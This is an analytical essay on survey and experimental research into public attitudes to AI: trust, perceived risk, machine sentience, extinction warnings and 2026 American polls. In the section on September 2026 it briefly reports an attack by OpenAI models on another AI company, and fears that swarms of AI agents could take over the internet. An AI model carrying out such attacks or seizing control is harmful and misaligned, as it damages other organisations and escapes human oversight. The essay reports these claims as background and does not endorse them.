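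The two kinds of trust also go together, with a correlation of 0.44, so each may be standing in for the other. Statisticians use the partial correlation to estimate how strongly two things are related among people who are alike on a third. With *r* for the ordinary correlations, and with *x* as perceived risk, *y* as trust in government and *z* as trust in technology companies, the formula is:

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub> · *r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)]

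Lundgren and Tallberg's figures give a partial correlation between trust in the government and perceived AI risk of (−0.26 + 0.37 × 0.44) / 0.83, or about −0.12. Among people who trust technology companies equally, those who trust the government more see only slightly less risk in AI. When trust in the government is held constant instead, the correlation between trust in companies and perceived risk is about −0.29. Trust in companies therefore seems to matter more than trust in the government, as we would expect if people fear AI because of who builds it.

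Some features of the survey could distort these correlations:

- Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries. If people in one country are both more trusting and more optimistic about AI, that difference adds to the correlation even if trust makes no difference within any country. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, and they reported very high trust in Edelman's poll.
- The risk question sets opportunity against risk, so someone who sees a great deal of both has to choose a middle answer.
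- Respondents answered the risk question at the start and the trust questions near the end. In between, they read about AI's benefits and dangers in three areas and compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating it, which could have affected how much trust they reported.

Careless answers probably didn't create the negative correlation (-0.37) between trust and perceived risk. Someone who clicked the same number throughout would appear to have high trust and high perceived risk, or low trust and low perceived risk. Both patterns push the correlation upwards, so it might be more strongly negative without careless respondents. Such answers would also inflate the correlation between the two kinds of trust.

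### Trust and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, again from 1 to 7. They used a regression to estimate how support varied with each characteristic among people who were alike on the others, adjusting for country, age, sex, education, income, occupation and political ideology. The table shows how much higher support was among people who scored high on each characteristic than among those who scored low. If an interval in the last column includes zero, the true difference could be zero.

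| High compared with low | Difference in support (points out of 7) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| Education | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Knowledge of AI | +0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| Trust in technology companies | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| Trust in government | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

Perceived risk mattered about five times as much as either kind of trust. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that neither kind is significantly related to support for regulation, although their table marks trust in technology companies as significant. That estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. In a second analysis, which compared supporters of regulation with everyone else, high trust in the companies was associated with 30% higher odds of support, and this result passed the threshold. The evidence for a link is borderline, and any link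 is small.

People with more trust were, if anything, keener on regulation. This is unexpected because people who distrust technology companies have more reason to want the law to restrain them. One explanation is agreement bias, since people who tend to choose high numbers would report both high trust and strong agreement that AI requires regulation. Another is that people who trust companies and governments expect the rules to work.

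The regression could also miss part of trust's effect. Suppose that distrust of companies makes people see more risk, and that seeing more risk makes them want regulation. Comparing people who see equal risk then leaves out this effect of distrust. The estimate of +0.13 covers only the remaining effect, and the total effect of trust could be smaller or even negative. The unadjusted correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation is 0.04, so any opposing effects nearly cancel out.

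Trust seems to matter more for people's views on who should write the rules. When respondents chose between pairs of proposals, they usually preferred rules written by government authorities to those written by technology companies, but people with high trust in the companies preferred government only slightly. After adjustment for the other features of a proposal, Brazilians were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it if technology companies had written it, while Chinese respondents were about 10 points less likely.

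### Cultural values

Distrust of companies may be part of a wider outlook. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults that measured four such outlooks, which it calls cultural values. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups. Risk-averse people avoid risks in everyday life. Techno-sceptics are uneasy about new technology and cynical about its developers' motives.

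Techno-scepticism is the closest of the four to institutional distrust. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured it with four statements. One is that new technologies "are more about making profits" than about improving lives, and the other three are about fear and discomfort, such as "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". Someone who agrees with that statement will almost certainly be wary of AI, whatever they think of the companies, so the measure can't show how much of the wariness comes from distrust.

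O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model, in which researchers specify which attitudes they think influence which others, and a computer finds the strengths of those influences that best reproduce the correlations in the data. They assumed that cultural values influence the perceived benefits of AI, and that both influence support for using and governing it. They then compared how much of the variation in people's answers the model could explain with and without the influence of cultural values.

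| Opinion | Explained with cultural values | Explained without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Including cultural values more than doubled the explained variation for every opinion except support for using AI. Values may still be relevant to that support. People who think AI will benefit them usually want it used, and the model without values included perceived benefits, which could explain the same variation.

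Individualists were more supportive of using AI than others, and techno-sceptics were less so. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also tended to support it more, which is the opposite of what studies of other technologies have found. Agreement bias may partly explain this, because someone who agrees with most statements will seem both cautious about life and in favour of AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues got similar results when they excluded inattentive respondents, but attentive people can have this bias too.

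The model can't show that values cause opinions about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that a model with different causal links could fit the data equally well, so they have to justify theirs mainly by theory. Because the public rarely discussed AI, they assumed that it could not change people's values. That was reasonable in 2021 but would be hard to defend in 2026, when about half of American adults use chatbots and news about AI could easily make someone more sceptical of technology in general.

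O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also tested whether people with technical training favour AI out of self-interest. They surveyed 425 students from a master's-level AI course, most of whom worked in computing. The students were much more positive than the public about AI's benefits to society, including in potentially very profitable fields such as self-driving cars. But they were slightly less positive about systems that recommend news and products, which are also very profitable, and they supported government regulation about as much as the public did. Their enthusiasm therefore doesn't look like a simple defence of the industry, though executives may differ from students in this.

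### Three explanations for the same numbers

If a survey finds that people who dislike AI companies are more worried about AI, the dislike may cause the worry, the worry may cause the dislike (reverse causation), or something else may affect both (confounding). Figures from a British poll help to show how all three can produce the same result. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 34% of people who use AI daily have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 76% of people who don't use it.

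Suppose a survey covers 1,000 daily users and 1,000 non-users with those views of the companies, and 30% of the daily users and 70% of the non-users are worried about AI, whatever they think of the companies. The 30% and 70% are invented.

| | Unfavourable to AI companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 340 people, 102 worried (30%) | 660 people, 198 worried (30%) |
| Non-users | 760 people, 532 worried (70%) | 240 people, 168 worried (70%) |
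| Total | 1,100 people, 634 worried (58%) | 900 people, 366 worried (41%) |

Opinions of AI companies make no difference to worry in this example. The bottom row still shows a gap of 17 points because non-users dislike the companies more, so they make up most of the first column, and they also worry more. A newspaper could easily report the gap as evidence that distrust of AI companies makes people fear AI. A researcher could discover the mistake only if the survey had asked about AI use, by comparing users with users and non-users with non-users.

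Now suppose that worry comes first and turns people against the companies. In the same answers, 634 of the 1,000 worried people (63%) dislike the companies, compared with 466 of the 1,000 others (47%). If the gap in a real survey remained after dividing people by AI use, this explanation would still be possible. Only repeated interviews with the same people could rule it out.

Adjusting for AI use can also understate the effect of distrust. YouGov found that 69% of people who had stopped using AI had an unfavourable view of the companies, a share much closer to that of non-users than to that of daily users. Some of them may have stopped because they distrusted the companies. If so, use is partly a result of distrust, and holding use constant removes some of distrust's effect.

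The correlation of -0.37 in Lundgren and Tallberg's study isn't adjusted for income, general pessimism or use of AI, all of which could affect both trust and perceived risk. Fear of AI could also plausibly lower trust in technology companies, because many people now know those companies mainly for AI. The result is consistent with distrust of the companies raising fear of AI, but it doesn't establish that it does.

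### The missing evidence on machine sentience

None of these surveys asked whether AI can feel, so they can't show whether people who distrust scientists or companies are more likely to believe in machine sentience. Dreksler and colleagues asked whose opinion on machine sentience should count, but not whom people trust.

Eom and colleagues came closest to asking about machine sentience, with questions about what AI systems that generate text and images can do. About 20% of respondents agreed that these systems can distinguish right from wrong, and 65% agreed that a system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Neither answer implies a belief that AI systems have feelings. People who would hold a system responsible may just want someone to answer for the damage. Eom and colleagues also don't report these answers separately for people with high and low trust in science.

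To fill this gap, researchers would need to ask the same people whether any existing AI is sentient and, in separate questions, how much they trust scientists and how much they trust AI companies. They would also need to ask about AI use, because people who use chatbots often see more consciousness in them and, at least in Britain, think better of the companies that make them.

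## Experiments that change the message or the speaker

Researchers can change people's stated beliefs about AI by changing what they read, though usually not by much. In one experiment that varied the speaker and the content separately, the content made a large difference and the speaker almost none. The experiment compared scientists with journalists on AI and the environment, so it did not test a warning from an AI company or a government.

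Most of these experiments randomly assigned people to messages, so age, politics and general pessimism can't easily explain the results, though they can in surveys that measure trust and views of AI together.

### Imagined experts and imagined machines

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola ran five experiments with 3,455 participants to find out what would persuade people that a future AI was conscious. They preregistered all five, recording their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

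Caviola described the main experiment in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*. More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in 2100 and having an hour-long video call with a new colleague called Emma, who is warm and a little shy and talks about her dreams. They then learned that Emma was an AI that looked and behaved exactly like a human. Participants rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which Emma, a human, a chimpanzee, an ant and ChatGPT had real feelings. Caviola recalled that the human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a little lower, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10.

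Each participant read one of six versions of the story. The second to fifth versions each added something to the one before.

| What participants imagined | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| One video call with Emma | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| Also, all experts agree that Emma is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant, well below the ant |
| Also, daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | Below the ant |
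| Also, Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| Also, Emma has a robot body that nobody could tell from a human one | Level with the ant |
| Emma is a childhood friend whose brain surgeons replaced with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The experts' agreement raised the ratings by a clear but limited amount. Caviola gave no figure, but Emma started just above ChatGPT and stayed well below the ant, so the gain must have been much less than 35 points. The gradual replacement of a human brain had the largest effect. That version also gave Emma a human past, a biological body and a lifelong friendship with the participant, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Everyone who imagined the emotional bond had also read that the experts agreed, so the experiment measures only what a bond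 adds to the experts' endorsement.

In the story, participants had to assume that philosophers, neuroscientists, consciousness researchers and AI researchers all agreed that Emma definitely had real feelings. A participant who deferred completely to these experts would have given Emma a rating near 100, but most participants did not defer to that extent.

Doubts about each expert's ability would not be enough to explain this. In the earlier formula for warnings, a well-trusted expert who can barely tell whether a machine is conscious raises a listener's belief from 10% to only 13%, but ten such experts who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to about 74%. To remain doubtful when all the experts agree, she has to think that they could all be making the same mistake. This is a reasonable suspicion about consciousness, because researchers rely on theories that are very hard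 to test and that they learn from one another.

Some participants may have thought the experts had to be wrong. Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. Under Bayes' rule, evidence cannot move someone who gives a claim no chance, so a person who is certain that machines can't feel would respond to a unanimous endorsement by trusting the experts less. Others may have believed the experts but thought Emma's feelings were weak, since the question was about how much she felt, not whether she felt anything.

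Ladak and Caviola also report that many participants gave the more advanced systems very low ratings while others gave very high ones. An average of 30, for example, could come from 70% of people answering 5 and 30% answering 88, in which case the experts might have persuaded a minority completely and the rest not at all. Ladak and Caviola mention no measure of trust in their abstract, so it remains unclear whether the people who were persuaded were those who trust scientists.

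Emma and the experts were both fictional, so the result is a weak guide to how people would react to a real announcement. Caviola himself warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, especially about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Talking with an AI every day for a year could change someone's mind more than reading a sentence about one.

### A chatbot that says it can suffer

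A chatbot's own claims to have feelings also had a small effect. Caviola describes a study he ran with the psychologist Carter Allen in which participants talked to a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as if it were sentient. The average rating of its sentience rose from 9.5 to 15.1 during the study, though participants tended to see its claims as pretence. The study had no comparison group that talked to an ordinary chatbot, so part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice.

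PRISM's interview gives more detail on what looks like the same project. Participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button marked "harm", after which the chatbot would complain of pain and beg them to stop. The researchers told participants that, according to experts, nobody could rule out that the AI really suffered. Participants had three chances to press the button and did so 1.4 times on average, although most rated the AI's capacity for suffering at or near zero.

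People gave up money to avoid hurting something they believed could not be hurt. When asked why, they usually said that it would still be wrong, or that they didn't want to be the kind of person who does that. The experts' caution may have contributed, but Caviola describes no comparison group that played without it. If people can treat a machine kindly without believing it feels, polls on machine sentience are a poor guide to how they will treat machines.

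### Headlines about extinction

The best evidence on the effects of warnings about AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain, they tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

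Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

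The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted *p*-value corrects for running many tests, which will produce some differences by luck.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
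| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, a quarter of a step on a five-point scale, and it was weaker on the ten-point scale. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could give a higher rating without expecting a catastrophe.

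The headlines did not make people worry less about present harms. The only sign that they might was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which disappeared in the larger Study 3. If anything, warnings about extinction made people slightly more worried about everything. In Study 3, participants rated AI as more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm whichever headlines they had read, which is consistent with the low ranking of extinction in the October Ipsos poll.

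Critics could accept these findings and still believe that extinction warnings distract from AI's current harms. Participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments show that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but provide little evidence about whether editors and politicians will give both enough attention.

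### Which warnings move people to act

Warnings about extinction do badly when people have to choose between them and other warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans from opt-in panels compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a politician.

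Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and worst or second worst in most groups, though they ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

These scores are relative, so the ranking could have been the same whether all 18 messages had moved people deeply or none had. The researchers also asked what would motivate people rather than what they believed. Someone may think extinction likely and still find a message about jobs more compelling. Similarly, a quarter of voters in Jain's poll expected extinction but did not name AI as a leading issue.

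Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Their test doesn't separate these explanations from simple disbelief. It also counts somewhat against the explanation about death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind too, yet they did better than messages about extinction.

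Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people who feel the system works against them see AI as part of that system, which would make distrust a cause of worry about AI. Their evidence is that wealthier people are both more trusting and more optimistic about AI, but this correlation could be confounded. The researchers want to build public pressure for AI regulation and accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

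### An evening at Harvard

A long argument in person could persuade people more than a headline. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about AI catastrophe. He spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

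About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Average estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

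The rise in the median overstates how persuasive the event was. Participants chose between seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. If experts who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, those two would both have gone down one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the arguments fail with experts. People who had already heard the arguments also had less to learn. Field similarly found that reading a short article barely changed the opinions of people trained in machine learning.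 But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an hour of discussion may have changed how expert some people felt.

Everyone heard the same talk, so this was not a randomised experiment. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. People who attend a lecture by someone who predicts disaster probably trust him more than most people do, so the event can't show how a distrustful audience would react.

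### Scientists against journalists

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the message and the speaker separately. They recruited 2,142 Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut buildings' energy use, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text credited scientific research and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

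Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups' averages were from that.

| | Credited to scientists | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal, but the speaker made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. With so many outcomes, chance would probably produce a result like that. Participants' own beliefs moved at most a little over a third of the way towards the text, so they weren't simply repeating what they had read. They placed the positive texts above +70 on the same scale and the negative ones below −70.

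Although the negative texts were only about energy, they also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The effects on people's expectations for their own lives and work were smaller, and were no longer clear without statistical adjustments. Bad news about one aspect of AI may make people more pessimistic about others, as the extinction headlines also seemed to.

The experiment was not a strong test of whether the speaker matters. A news article about energy research reports what scientists found, so participants could reasonably have seen both texts as science. Neither speaker seemed to gain from the claim, either. Participants would have been suspicious of an AI company that said its products saved energy, and they might have found one especially persuasive if it admitted that its products wasted energy.

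Even if trust matters a lot to each person, changing the speaker can make little difference on average. In the earlier example, a warning raised a trusting listener's belief to about 34% and a distrustful one's to 13%. Suppose that people who told Pew they had confidence in a group respond like the first listener and everyone else responds like the second. With Pew's shares as the weights, the average belief after a warning would then be:

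- from a scientist: 0.77 × 34% + 0.23 × 13% ≈ 29%
- from a journalist: 0.52 × 34% + 0.48 × 13% ≈ 24%
- from a technology leader: 0.33 × 34% + 0.67 × 13% ≈ 20%

In this example, trust makes a 21-point difference for an individual, but replacing the scientist with the journalist makes only a 5-point difference on average. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't show that people ignore who is speaking.

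### The experiment that would test distrust

To test whether distrust weakens a warning, researchers have to compare how the same speaker affects trusting and distrustful people. Brodeur and colleagues had the data for this comparison, because they asked about trust in scientists and in the news media before anyone read a text, but they used the answers only to adjust their estimates. They did not preregister a prediction that trusting people would respond more to scientists, and they list trust in specific institutions as a subject for future research.

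That comparison also needs many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group, or 784 in all. Brodeur and colleagues aimed for at least 394 per group. Testing whether the speaker's effect differs by 0.2 standard deviations between trusting and distrustful people requires a larger sample, because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own random error. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so she needs 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in all. In the energy experiment, about 850 people read each text, counting both speakers, so the experiment could have detected only a much larger difference in the speaker's effect.

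None of these experiments attributed the same warning about AI to a professor, a company executive, an official and a religious leader. None used politicians as speakers either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to ask why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. American parties have begun to diverge on AI, so an experiment with party leaders as speakers would be more informative now than after voters have learned each party's view.

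None of the experiments showed people what real experts forecast. Accepting the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would make someone who thinks extinction likely less worried, and someone who thinks the idea absurd more worried. These changes could cancel out in an average even if everyone deferred completely to the experts, so researchers would need to record each person's belief before showing the forecast.

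### Minutes after reading

Participants in survey experiments usually answer within minutes of reading the message. Outside a survey, they would also hear from people who reject the warning, and they would forget much of what they read. Brodeur and colleagues leave open how long the effects they found last and what happens after repeated exposure.

National polls suggest that the effects of warnings don't simply accumulate. About as many Americans saw AI as a possible threat to human survival in September 2026 as in July 2023, despite three more years of warnings. The pollsters' questions differed, but if each warning raised worry permanently, the later figure would probably be much higher. The effects may fade, or reassuring messages may offset them.

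Many people had also heard the warnings before they took part in an experiment. By 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi ran theirs, the control group had lived through more than a year of headlines about AI and extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of hearing about the danger for the first time. The Harvard results fit this, since people new to the topic changed their views most.

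Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour. In the energy experiment, the negative texts lowered how much people said they would use chatbots in future by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, but had no clear effect on whether they would prefer an AI-enabled thermostat. Unusually, participants' choices in the game with the suffering chatbot cost them real money, though only a few cents.

### Whether news about AI changes trust

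Some of the correlation between distrust and fear of AI could arise because people's views of AI change their trust in institutions. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) comes close to testing this but doesn't measure trust in scientists or companies. In spring 2024, 1,491 members of an American probability panel read short news reports about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. They then rated how much they trusted each advance.

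People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 1.22 standard deviations in dating, 0.75 in language and 0.23 in medicine. Fear, excitement, and how useful and understandable people found the advance statistically accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine. That gap was concentrated among women, while older people were especially distrustful of AI in dating and language.

The two sets of reports differed in more than the word "AI". In dating, one group read about chatbots that people use as romantic partners, and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. The chatbots are a commercial product rather than a research finding, so people might well have trusted them less whatever technology they used. The reports also came from different sources. For language, the AI report was from BBC Science Focus and the comparison report was from Science Daily. Nikolova and Angrisani's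 results show that trust in AI depends heavily on what it is used for, which a single survey question about trust in AI can't capture, but the results don't isolate the effect of AI itself.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) provides evidence that views of AI can change trust in institutions. Its first analysis used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, conducted in April and May 2021 according to *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026). People who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political and social background.

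Granulo and colleagues then ran preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI. The American experiment replicated the British result, which makes a chance finding unlikely. But because the experiments compared two scenarios, some of the difference may come from the job-creation scenario raising trust.

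The prediction of job losses would have been familiar to many readers. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that 37.5% of respondents already believed AI had a range of harmful economic effects, such as lower wages and fewer jobs, while 33.5% thought it complemented workers' skills. A short text may therefore work by reminding people of a fear they already have. In *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from LMU, the Munich university where he works, Granulo suggests that telling people democratic choices can shape AI's future could change such beliefs. The experiments did not test that message, because they compared two predictions about jobs.

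In their experiments, Granulo and colleagues asked participants about democracy, so their result makes it more plausible that fear of AI explains some of the link between distrust of government and perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found that perceived risk is more strongly linked to distrust of technology companies. News that AI will take people's jobs could easily lower trust in the companies that build it, perhaps by more than it lowers trust in democracy, but Granulo and colleagues didn't measure that.

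## Polls during the public disputes of 2026

None of the experiments on AI warnings used a politician as the speaker. But in September 2026, President Trump publicly dismissed warnings that several heads of AI companies had just given, and pollsters were interviewing Americans that same week. If elite cues shape beliefs about AI, Republicans should have become less worried relative to Democrats after he spoke. Testing this properly requires answers to an identically worded question from before and after his remarks. Few of the results published that autumn have an earlier figure for the same wording, and so much happened within a few days that even a clear change would have several possible causes.

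### A week of warnings and denials

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in the second week of September and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. The Blaze reported similar warnings from several current and former Anthropic employees.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) gives his main reasons as AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei worried that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competitors of Amodei's company, Anthropic, agreed with him over the weekend.

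Trump replied on 14 September in six social media posts, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Americans should not be scared, and that companies begging for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". The same day, Microsoft published a code of conduct requiring AI models to remain subordinate to humanity, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*.

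Two political opponents, Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, took the other side and planned to appear together on 15 September to call for "pro-human" AI. The Pulse of NH reported that Trump also met several technology leaders at the White House that month and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

### Cues that pointed both ways

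Trump linked AI to subjects on which the parties already disagree. He compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and to the Russia investigation, and he accused Democrats of promoting fear of AI. In an August 2025 poll, the parties differed much more about climate change than about AI risk. Ipsos (2025) asked a probability sample of 4,446 Americans whether climate change was making extreme heatwaves more frequent, and 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans agreed. When Ipsos asked the same people whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful that they might risk the future of humankind, 65% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreed.

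Republicans also heard opposing cues from people on their own side. In the same survey, 84% of them had a favourable opinion of Trump, 79% of Vance and 69% of Musk. Those opinions were a year old by September 2026, but a Republican who still liked all three would have heard Trump and Vance dismiss a danger that Musk took seriously. Democrats heard Sanders propose a ban on developing superintelligence and Senator Chris Van Hollen call for a pause until the government has rules in place, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported. But one of the loudest calls to slow down came from Musk, whom 90% of Democrats had viewed unfavourably.

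Both sides appealed to distrust of elites. Trump said that a conspiracy was under way against AI and data centres. Bannon said that "the Oligarchs" had lied from the beginning about the dangers. Someone who believes that powerful people hide things could accept either claim, but Trump's would make them less afraid of AI and Bannon's more afraid.

Many Americans were open to such stories. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that 75% of Americans felt the government's files on the accused sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein had lowered their trust in the country's political and business leaders. The share was 86% among Democrats and 67% among Republicans.

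Ipsos asked in the same words in August 2025 and June 2026 whether the federal government was hiding information about Epstein's alleged clients. The share who thought it was rose from 60% to 66% among Republicans and from 85% to 88% among Democrats. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% to 49%. Republicans as a group therefore didn't become more worried about AI as they grew more suspicious of the government, although suspicion about one scandal is a narrow measure of trust.

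Trump's posts also combined two messages that could reassure Republicans in different ways. He said that the danger was imaginary, which is an elite cue, and that his presence in office was protection enough, which is a claim about who controls AI. Even if a poll showed Republican worry falling after 14 September, it couldn't show which message had worked.

### The Politico poll

Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. About two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The table also gives The Blaze's figures for people who voted for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024.

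| | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The headline figure of 63% is the sum of the first three rows. It includes everyone who chose "moderate", which could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, close to the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the October Ipsos poll.

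The total doesn't suggest that the warnings caused a surge of fear. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. In August 2025, 58% told Ipsos that AI might put the future of humankind at risk. The three questions differ, so comparing them could miss a rise or fall of several points. A very large rise would probably still be visible, since the Politico poll began the day after Amodei's essay.

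Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but they differed by 14 points on pausing development. Trump voters did not clearly back the president's position. Slightly more of them wanted a pause than wanted to continue, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The 48% support for a pause in Politico's poll is hard to interpret. According to The Express Tribune, the pause option described AI as already "good enough", so it could attract people content with today's chatbots as well as people who fear the next ones. CBS News reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing down to stopping. Some people who chose a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

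Among all adults, 22% didn't know whether to pause or continue. The share was lower among each candidate's voters, so it must have been above 22% among people who had voted for neither. People who don't vote may also pay less attention to politicians, so a quarrel between party leaders might reach them late or not at all.

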